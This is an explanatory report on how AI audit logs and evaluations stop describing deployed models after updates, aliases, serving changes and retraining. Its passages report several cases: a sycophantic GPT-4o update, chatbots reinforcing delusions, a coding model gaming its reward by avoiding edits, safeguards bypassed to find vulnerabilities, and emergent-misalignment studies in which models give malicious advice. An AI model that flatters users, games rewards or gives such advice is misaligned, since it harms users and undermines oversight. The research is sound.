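# Audit drift: when AI audit logs stop describing the model in use

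## What audit logs record and how deployed models change

Audit drift is the growing mismatch between the stored records of an AI system and the system that people later use those records to describe. A company tests a model in January and logs its decisions through the spring. By autumn, the software sold under the same name may have different learned parameters or different filters around it, or it may be another model altogether. A reader who takes the January test result and the spring logs as an account of the autumn system can go wrong without noticing. The term "audit drift" is loose and not established, and researchers who work on the problem mostly call it something else.

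### Weights, snapshots and aliases

This report covers machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training produces weights, the numbers that, together with the model's architecture (its fixed plan of calculation), determine how it turns an input into an output. A simple credit-scoring model may have a few dozen weights. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, puts the number between a billion and a trillion for large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by reading that many weights, so people run it and record what it does.

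The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model: developers train it, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. The deployed model does not learn from its users. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking up stored text and adding it to the input, while the weights stay the same. To improve the model, the developer collects feedback, then trains, tests and releases a new version. New versions can come out weeks apart. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the release of GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, GPT-5.5 on 24 April and GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

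A snapshot is one fixed set of weights that a customer can name and call again. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at a different snapshot later. The two can look alike. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains in *Model IDs and versioning* that `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, whose weights will never change, while the very similar `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` follows the model in use in ChatGPT, and the changelog has entries for a new snapshot behind it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. A log that holds only the words "chat-latest" for that summer could refer to any of several models. (OpenAI recommends a named model for production use and offers the alias for trying out improvements.)

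The last stage is retirement. Anthropic classes its models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. A deprecated model still works for existing customers until a set date, and a retired one is unavailable. The interval between notice and shutdown can be short. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that on 2 June 2026 the company told developers that three names for its older image models would stop working on 1 December. After such a date, an outside reader can no longer query the model that a record describes.

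### Three kinds of record

People use "audit log" for several different things, and a change of model affects them differently. Take an imaginary lender that scores loan applications with a model called `credit-scorer`. Its files might contain these entries:

| Kind of record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Event record | 3 March 2026, 14:02. Application 4471. Model: `credit-scorer`. Score 0.41, pass mark 0.50. Outcome: refusal, confirmed by officer 17. |
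| Evaluation record | 12 January 2026. `credit-scorer`, run on 10,000 past applications. Approval rate 62% for men, 58% for women. |
| Explanation record | Application 4471. Largest factor against: debts at 45% of income. Advice to applicant: with debts at 36% the score would reach the pass mark. |

An event record is an entry about something that happened. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Software teams have begun to standardise the format. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software, and the sample values in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* for one call to a language model include a response number, a count of 100 units of text in and 180 out, and the name of the model that answered, `gpt-4-0613`. The standard has separate fields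 for the model requested and the model that responded, which can differ when the customer requests a model by an alias. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends both fields as clues to the system actually in use.

An evaluation record is a dated result of testing or auditing a model. System cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model, contain many of them, as do the bias audits that New York City has required since July 2023 from employers who use AI tools in hiring. Facchini (2026) points out in *Auditing a Moving Target* that a New York audit serves as evidence for up to a year after the test, on the unstated assumption that the tool behaves much the same throughout.

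Explanation records are stored accounts of why a model gave an output. For a model that scores applicants, this may be a list of how much each fact about the applicant counted, or advice on what the applicant could change. For a language model, it may be the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

The lender refused application 4471 on 3 March, and installing a new model in April does not change that. The approval rates of 12 January also describe the past, but hardly anyone reads them to learn about January. A compliance officer who opens the file in October wants to know whether the lender is treating women fairly then. The applicant who received the advice about debts may spend six months paying them down before applying again, and whatever model is in use by then will assess the new application.

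### Who reads the records, and when

The organisation that runs an AI system is usually the first to read its audit log, and even it may do so months after the events recorded. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. The complaint comes months after the conversation. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the model was live in that channel, which prompt templates and settings were active, who had approved the release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads in many organisations. In the paper's second case, a hospital system's note-writing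 assistant may have contributed to delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. The safety office notices the pattern only through a cluster of incident reports several months after rollout, and has to trace how the settings changed across all the affected visits.

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, distinguishes internal auditors from external ones and audits before release from audits after it. An audit after release may follow a particular event, recur at intervals or run continuously. Auditors often work from event records, and they produce an evaluation record that someone else, often a regulator, relies on. Courts tend to get involved last, when a person disputes a decision, and by then the system may have changed many times.

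### What can change after release

A weight update is any change to the weights of a deployed model. The simplest kind is scheduled retraining, which is routine well beyond chatbots. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, using data on 25 product configurations over five years. The models have to learn from each new configuration's data without losing accuracy on older configurations still in production. Researchers call this loss of accuracy "forgetting". Because of it, an update for the newest product can make an earlier test result for an older one inaccurate, even though the older product has not changed.

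Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset. The bank in the invented case fine-tunes a purchased model on its own customer-service transcripts. The third form is learning from live use, in which the data come from the people the system is serving at the time.

Serving changes alter what surrounds the weights and involve no new training. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists system prompts (standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation), safety classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, document retrieval, tool access, routing of requests between models, and limits on the computation used per answer. The paper classes quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, as a change to the model itself. Quantization fits equally well among the serving changes, since it can be done without new training.

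Even a snapshot with fixed weights can behave differently over time, because the software around it can change. Anthropic guarantees fixed weights for each model ID but says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can change, occasionally with minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's changelog lists two such changes from early 2026. On 3 February, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged. On 13 March, it fixed a small bug in the component that feeds images to GPT-5.4 and told customers that some uses might see better results. The name "GPT-5.4" stayed the same, so image test scores from 12 March and 14 March would carry identical labels.

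In a replacement, a different model takes over the old one's role or name. The changes to the model behind `chat-latest` are replacements, and so are those behind `deepseek-chat`. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered `deepseek-chat` continuously since May 2024, while Abraham and Bucknall report that the model behind the name advanced through several versions. Sometimes the old name disappears too, and the customer has to choose a successor. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit had used.

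AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, have more parts that can change. One is the scaffolding, the program that runs the model in a loop and gives it access to tools. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists new tools and scaffolding updates among the changes that can invalidate earlier safety evidence.

### Learning from live use

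For a model that learns continuously, Nagaraj writes the change at each step as

W(t+1) = W(t) − η(t) · ∇L(W(t), B(t)) + ξ(t)

Here W(t) is the full set of weights at step t and B(t) is the latest batch of production data. L measures the error on that batch, and ∇L gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights towards smaller errors. The learning rate η(t) sets the size of the move, and ξ(t) is random noise. The model's weights therefore depend on who has been using it, and there is no natural boundary between versions.

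In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that learning of this kind had not arrived at scale for the most advanced models. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, was already using something close to it in a narrower product, its model Composer, which writes and edits programs on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, published by Cursor on 26 March 2026) describes releasing an improved version "as often as every five hours". RL, or reinforcement learning, trains a model by giving it a numerical reward for good results. Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version for serious regressions. If the results are good, Cursor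 releases the new version and begins the next cycle with data from its users.

Online reinforcement learning requires frequent releases, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, about the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The calculation that updates the model is valid only for data produced by that same version, so after each update the company has to release the new version to users to collect new data. For Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, a round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The three add that most other language-model developers release a new model only every few months.

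Cursor reports updating Composer as often as every five hours, and each version's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Composer therefore changes in frequent steps, whereas Nagaraj's equation describes continuous change. This difference matters little to anyone relying on an old test result, because at that pace there would be about 1,750 new versions in a year, the period for which a New York bias audit remains usable. The developer does not always want the changes. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one stage learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward scheme did not penalise it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less, and changed the reward.

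### Other names for the problem

In the management of statistical models, "drift" already has a settled meaning, which is nearly the opposite of audit drift. Nagaraj notes that banks monitoring for "model drift" assume the model stays fixed and look for a decline in its accuracy as the world around it changes. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) similarly distinguishes a shift in the requests a frozen model receives from a shift in the model's own performance caused by an update. If the lender's applicants grow poorer while `credit-scorer` stays the same, the January audit still describes the right model, but it was made on a different population.

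For the case in which the system itself changes, the vocabulary depends on what each author set out to study:

- Facchini uses *temporal validity* for the period during which an audit result remains a true description of what the audited name returns. *Version drift* is Facchini's term for a change in how a provider serves the same model, and *product drift* for the replacement or removal of the model.
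- Abraham and Bucknall call a change that materially affects behaviour, and that the provider does not publicly disclose, a *silent update*. The resulting difficulty of connecting a published evaluation to the system that users meet is the *verification gap*.
- Nagaraj calls the stretch between the last formal validation and the model's current state the *continuous validation gap*.
- *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, gives evidence a *validity period*, which ends on a set date or when something the evidence depends on changes, whichever comes first.
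- *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to research papers. It separates what a study measured at the time from what readers may infer about current models.

These terms overlap but are not interchangeable. A silent update does not necessarily make a test result false, and a fully announced replacement can make one useless. The literature is also thin in places. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on the validation of AI agents and found 105 concerned mainly with behaviour and only 14 with temporal validity.

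## What it means for a log to match a model

Suppose a lender's log shows that `credit-scorer` gave an applicant 0.46 on 20 January 2026, below the pass mark of 0.50. A reader who uses the entry to predict what the lender would do today is relying on an argument with three steps:

1. In January, `credit-scorer` gave this applicant a score below the pass mark, and the lender refused the loan.
2. The `credit-scorer` in use today scores such applicants as the January one did.
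3. Therefore the lender would refuse such an applicant today.

The log is evidence only for step 1. Step 2 is an assumption about the system that readers can easily make without noticing, and audit drift undermines it without affecting step 1.

### Identity, reproduction and description

A log can match a model in three ways. Let S be the complete system that handled the logged case, including its weights, filters, prompts and settings. Let x be the logged input, y the logged output, and T the system in use when somebody reads the log.

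- Identity holds if the record contains enough information to pick out S and no other system.
- Reproduction holds if S would return y again when given x.
- Description holds if T would return y when given x, or when given an input that resembles x in the respects that matter.

For an evaluation record, x is the whole set of test cases and y is the score. Facchini's temporal validity is close to description, except that it is tied to the model's name. If the lender retires `credit-scorer` and installs a successor under another name, the temporal validity of the old audit ends that day, even though the old result may still happen to describe the successor.

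Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so S may return different text on every run, and a rerun can at most confirm a similar spread of answers. Users can reduce the variation by fixing the random seed or by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model favour its most probable word. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that these controls work within one snapshot and do not guarantee that the same snapshot is still deployed. Someone who runs a prompt at temperature zero in January and again in September may be comparing two models.

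A rerun may also be possible for the model's developer but not for the person reading the log. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It could therefore run a retired Claude model again, but a customer with an old log could not. Anthropic would also need the old filters and prompts to rebuild S completely.

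Each relation can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the lender's software stamps its entries "version 6" when version 7 is running, and version 7 is still in use in September. Identity has failed, but version 7 still gives the logged application the same score, and the entry is still a good guide to what a similar applicant would get. Strict reproduction can fail even when a chatbot's log records the exact snapshot and that snapshot is still in service and behaving as before, because the chatbot may never give a particular logged answer in the same words again. If the lender archives version 7 and switches to version 8, an investigator can look up which version handled the January application and rerun it, but will learn nothing about version 8. Only description has failed, so this is a pure case of audit drift.

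It is easy to find published research that doesn't identify exactly which model it used. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* examined 40 empirical papers and reports from the year to July 2026, and only seven gave a dated snapshot or something equally precise. The sample was chosen for variety, so the proportion may not hold for the field. Facchini's own 2025 audit did not store the model name returned with each response.

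### The January refusal

Suppose that `credit-scorer` has only three weights. Until the middle of March 2026 it calculates

score = 0.96 − 1.00·d − 0.10·m

where d is the applicant's debts as a share of income and m is the number of missed payments in the past year. The pass mark is 0.50. The January applicant has debts at 40% of income and one missed payment, so the score is 0.96 − 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.46, and the lender refuses the loan. On 16 March the lender retrains the model on newer repayment data. The name stays the same, and the calculation becomes

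score = 0.90 − 0.70·d − 0.10·m

In September three people open the file. One is an ombudsman settling a complaint, who needs to know which model produced the refusal. The log entry contains only the name `credit-scorer`, which both sets of weights share. She can tell which one it was if the lender kept a dated list of releases, because the refusal on 20 January came before the new weights were released on 16 March.

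An internal auditor tries to reproduce the refusal. He runs the application through the current `credit-scorer` and gets 0.90 − 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.52, which is a pass. The model has changed since the January entry, and the archived January weights would give 0.46. If he doesn't know this, he may suspect that the entry was a mistake or that someone altered it.

A debt adviser has a client in the same position as the January applicant and asks whether the lender would refuse that client today. The lender would not, but the adviser could not have learned this from the log, even if the auditor had attached the successful rerun of the old weights.

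A log can go out of date for some applicants and remain a sound guide for others. Application 4471, which the lender refused on 3 March with debts at 45% of income, would score 0.485 under the new weights if the applicant had one missed payment, and the lender would still refuse it. When debts are 20% of income, the old and new formulas give the same score, whatever the payment history. Among applicants with one missed payment, the update changes the outcome only for those whose debts are between 36% and about 43% of income.

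### Problems that resemble audit drift

Several better-known problems can also make a log misleading or useless. At the lender they would look like this:

| Problem | Example | Difference from audit drift |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Applicants in September have higher debts than those in January. | The model is the same, and any given applicant would get the same score. |
| Concept drift | Interest rates rise, and people with debts at 35% of income now default more often. | The correct answer has changed, while the model's answer has not. |
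| Falling accuracy | More of the approved borrowers default. | This concerns the quality of the predictions, whether or not the records fit the model. |
| Tampering | An employee changes 0.46 to 0.52 in the file. | The entry becomes false about January itself. |
| Missing logs | The file has no entry for 20 January. | There is no record to go out of date. |
| Wrong explanation | The file gives the missed payment as the main reason, although debts counted for four times as much. | The explanation did not fit the January model either. |

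Data drift is the easiest of these to confuse with audit drift. Suppose the January audit found that the lender approved 62% of men, and the September figure is 55%. The model may have changed, or the applicants may have become poorer. An auditor can check by running the January test applications through the September model. If the result is still 62%, the change in applicants accounts for the difference. Data drift and concept drift can also lead to audit drift, because companies often retrain a model in response to them. The lender's March update may have been the right remedy for declining accuracy, but it put the January records out of date.

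Audit drift can occur even while a model improves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), on managing updates to third-party language models, cites research on "negative flips", which are cases that a new version handles worse even though its average performance has risen. A company that tracks only average performance would miss these cases.

Protection against tampering does not help either. Nagaraj proposes a log in which each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint calculated partly from the one before, so that editing any entry later breaks every fingerprint after it. With such a log, the lender could prove that nobody had changed the January record, but the record would still describe the January model.

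### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes version drift from product drift by whether a model's name still refers to the same model. Adding a safety filter to an unchanged model is version drift, which corresponds to a serving change. Product drift corresponds to a replacement. For example, on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash`.

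Neither term fits the lender's retraining in March. The weights changed, so the lender wasn't just delivering the same model in a new way, and no outside provider swapped one product for another. Nor does either term fit gradual weight updates by any organisation that runs its own model. Facchini deliberately excludes such systems, arguing that the ordinary audit still works because the organisation that holds the weights decides when they change. This seems too generous. The lender knows when to repeat an audit because it controls the timing, but if it doesn't repeat the audit, the old one still goes out of date. The models that Nagaraj studies are an extreme case because their owners update them continually.

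Cases where a provider retrains a model but keeps its name are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch, each involving new training. Whether these updates were product drift depends on what "GPT-4o" means. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish snapshot identifiers from family identifiers, which stand for a whole product line. Facchini's test gives a clear answer for a snapshot identifier, but a family identifier still applies however often the provider retrains the model.

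Both terms also refer to causes, which outsiders often cannot see. When `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` produced a different pattern of results after a year, Facchini could not tell from the outputs whether OpenAI had changed the delivery or substituted another model. The paper claims only that the outputs returned under that name had changed, which is enough to matter to someone relying on the old audit.

### Hard cases

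A change of weights does not by itself cause audit drift. If the lender doubled every weight and the pass mark, every decision would stay the same. The old decisions would still describe the new model, although the log would need a new version label to identify that model. Nagaraj makes a similar point about large models, that a big change in the weights may barely affect the outputs, while a small change in a sensitive direction may affect them a great deal. In practice, a claim that the outputs have not changed covers only the inputs somebody tried. A lender who tested only applicants with debts at 20% of income would have concluded that the March update made no difference.

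Claude Fable 5 is a well-documented example of the reverse case, in which a new filter is added while the weights stay fixed. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for all users.

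Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Facchini records the redeployment as a case of version drift with a known date and unchanged weights.

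A log entry from 10 June might record Fable 5 helping a programmer find a bug. In July, the name "Fable 5" still refers to the same weights, but the same request might now trigger the classifier, in which case Opus 4.8 would answer it. The June log has therefore become a less reliable guide to programming requests. It is probably just as reliable as before for requests to translate a letter, which have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

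This case is also why S is defined as the complete system. If only the weights counted, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be one system, and a safety test of either would cover both. Facchini's categories fit this case less well, because the new filter is version drift but a different model answers blocked requests. Anthropic announced the redeployment with a date, so it was not a silent update.

The effect of a serving change can depend on how the user reaches the model. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Reasoning effort is roughly how much the model works through a problem before answering. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the change did not affect the weights or the API, which customers' own software uses to call the model. An evaluation made through the API in February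 would have remained sound for API customers but become less reliable for Claude Code users.

When a company reverses an update, an old record can become accurate again. OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Results from a flattery test run in early April would have been misleading that weekend and accurate again by midweek. Logs from the weekend accurately describe a version that most users had for about three days.

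The mismatch in audit drift usually grows, then, but it can also shrink. Nagaraj's measure of total change shows why a count of updates is a poor guide to it. The measure is

Δ(t) = δ(1) + δ(2) + … + δ(t)

where each δ is the difference in outputs between one version and the next on a fixed set of inputs. Nagaraj warns that Δ measures activity and is not a distance from the starting point. After a complete rollback the total has grown twice, once for the update and once for its reversal, while the model is back where it began.

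Sometimes two versions are in service at once, as they were during the GPT-4o rollout. OpenAI also tries out candidate versions on a small number of users before a launch. It can happen by accident too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a longer input limit. In such a period "the system now in use" is a mixture. If a share q of requests goes to configuration B and the rest to A, the probability of output y for input x is

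P(y | x) = (1 − q) · P_A(y | x) + q · P_B(y | x)

Suppose A makes a certain error in 2% of its answers and B makes it in 50%. If q is 0.8%, the overall error rate is about 2.4%. An earlier test result of 2% still describes the service as a whole fairly well, but it is badly wrong for the few users whose requests reach B. A model name and a date cannot establish which configuration handled a given request, so establishing identity here requires a marker on each log entry.

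### Whether old logs become false

A record with a date and a precise model name stays true after the model changes, contrary to the strong claim that audit drift makes old logs false. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* contrasts two ways of reporting one result. The statement that GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68% is a dated observation, so no later release can make it false. The statement that large language models achieve 68% may stop being true, because it describes a changing population. The strong claim is partly right about documents that make statements of this second kind. A compliance summary that reads "`credit-scorer` treats men and women alike" can become false after it is filed, because its author left out the date and the version.

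The weak claim is that old logs stop supporting conclusions about the present. This holds, but often only for some conclusions. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* proposes judging each conclusion separately. It describes accuracy scores, rankings and refusal behaviour as highly sensitive to a new release, while findings about students' trust or how an office adopts AI may last longer. Nobody has yet validated this scheme.

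Facchini goes further, arguing that until researchers understand how version drift and product drift affect a measurement, an audit result is evidence only for the day it was collected, and anyone who says it is still valid must prove it. Facchini's own results suggest that this is too strict. The audit asked models to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, and on the original pitch every model tested in 2025 and 2026 favoured founders from elite universities. A regulator could have used the 2025 audit to predict the direction of the bias correctly for every model tested a year later, but could not have predicted its size, or that DeepSeek's new model would show it mainly in whether it invested and much less in how much.

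## How far behaviour and capability move away from the record

In 2023, a test of GPT-4 could go badly out of date within three months. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks, including 1,000 questions on whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on these questions fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 answered "not prime" almost every time, so it was right about half the time. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June.

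The three researchers chose simple tasks to show that large changes can happen, and did not try to measure how common they are. Finding out how long an evaluation record usually stays accurate requires repeating the same test after a long interval and measuring how much the answers vary when nothing has changed.

### A fairness audit repeated after a year

Facchini's audit of investment decisions comes close to this. Each model reads a pitch for an AI language-learning startup and a short profile of its founder, then answers whether it would invest and how many euros. The founder's name signals a gender and one of six origins, with three names for each combination. The profile also lists either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Together these make 216 profiles. Facchini submitted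 each profile 25 times, which gives 5,400 calls per model and pitch. The audit ran on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026, and 18 and 19 October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

Of the four models from 2025, only the snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available under its name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts. The table gives its results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

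| Effect on the amount offered | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
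| University in the UK | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Name effects are relative to White American founders, and country effects are relative to US universities. A joint test of all nine effects shows a change between the two Septembers (F(9,35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). The extra money for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and the premium for French names disappeared.

The evidence that any single effect changed is weaker. If every call counts as an independent observation, the falls in the elite and French premiums both remain statistically significant after a correction for testing nine effects at once. But the audit uses only 36 founder names, six of them French, so a change in the model's response to one or two French names could look like a change in its treatment of French founders generally. When Facchini calculates the uncertainty across names, no single change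 remains significant after the correction. An organisation relying on the 2025 audit could have learned from the repeat that the old results, taken together, no longer described the model, but it could not have said with confidence which of them had changed.

The October run gives a rough idea of ordinary variation. The elite premium moved by about 0.01 in five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the year. The female premium moved about as much in five weeks as over the year, so its apparent rise may be noise.

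The cause of the change is impossible to determine. The 2025 records lack the name of the model that answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` gave the 2025 answers is the code that made the calls.

### What successors keep and what they change

Facchini also compared each 2025 model with the successor its provider offered in 2026. The overall pattern of effects differed in all four pairs. The DeepSeek pair is the most instructive. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded founders from elite universities at a rate 0.07 higher than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,400 more. In the 2026 model, the gap in the funding rate rose to 0.33, while the gap in the amount given to funded founders fell to €9,400. A compliance officer who monitored only those amounts would have recorded a fall of more than two-thirds in the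 bias. But with rejected founders counted as receiving zero, the average gap more than doubled, from about €31,400 to €75,100.

For Mistral, the French developer, the choice of statistic also affects whether bias appears to have grown. The elite premium rose from d = 0.23 to 0.51, while the gap in euros fell slightly, though not by enough to rule out chance. The d value rose because the new model's offers varied much less, and dividing the same gap by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger d.

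Facchini tested only the OpenAI pair on the same day, and that pair's change in the elite premium is not statistically significant after correction. The other pairs were tested a year apart, so their differences may reflect other changes during that year as well as the change of model. Facchini formed the hypotheses for both comparisons after collecting the data, and presents them as a check on a theory of why audit evidence expires.

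The same data are good evidence that some audit findings last. The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs across five providers, with d between 0.17 and 0.88. In October 2026 Facchini tested six models on six pitches from different industries, and the premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's `gpt-5.6-sol`.

The size of the premium was less stable, only partly because of time. For every model except `gpt-5.6-sol`, the largest premium among the six pitches was at least 1.6 times the smallest. The premium for `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` shrank by a factor of about 1.3 over the year, so it varied more between industries than over time. However, Facchini ran the pitches in a fixed order and cannot fully separate the effect of their content from that of their timing.

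Some models' results varied over much shorter periods. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name and settings. The premium for `gpt-5.6-sol` fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single September run. Facchini repeated each run only once and cannot say whether Claude's change was real or noise. This makes it hard to decide how long an audit should remain valid.

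A much larger change occurred behind an alias. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond over 20 turns to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It compares its own tests from October 2025 with another benchmark's results from August, using the same 14 opening prompts and the same alias, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful behaviour such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio. GPT-4o stayed roughly level over the same two months. An alias is expected to point to different models over time, so this is less surprising than a change in a snapshot, but a safety assessment filed under that name in August would have been badly out of date by October.

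Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model can behave differently through the API than in the app, even on the same date. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI offers that API model for evaluating the app. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the app showed more harmful behaviour. The study covered only 56 conversations, but such differences matter because most evaluations use the API, while most of the public uses the app.

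### Why a narrow update can change behaviour widely

The researchers in these studies had no access to the providers' weights, so their results can't show what a particular weight update does. Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves can test this, and they have found that training on one subject can change behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves. They called this "emergent misalignment".

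The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions selected because they gave interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for three models fine-tuned narrowly on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports, respectively. Each rate comes from 1,344 answers to 168 prompts outside the training subject.

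In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank.

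To see what had changed inside the models, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into a large number of separate features, many of which a person can interpret. They took these steps:

1. They recorded how active each feature was on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning.
2. They picked out the features whose activity had increased most.
3. They strengthened each of these artificially in the original GPT-4o and weakened it in the misaligned copies, to see whether behaviour followed.

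One feature stood out, and the team interpreted it as a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The original model could already represent a malicious character, and the bad advice made that character more active. This would explain how training on car repairs can affect answers about money. After further training on only about 200 harmless examples, the model that had learned insecure code no longer showed misalignment.

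Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in each of two training runs. The misalignment also tended to appear late. Eight steps into a 40-step run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task but was still about as well aligned as the comparison model. Two versions of a model trained on identical data for different lengths of time may therefore need separate evaluation records.

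In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 misaligning datasets and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much worse it became. They measured each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565, while the larger Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. The training method may have reached fewer parts of the Qwen model because of its unusual architecture. The study used a wider range of training data than Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment but only one training run for each combination, and the disagreement about size remains unresolved.

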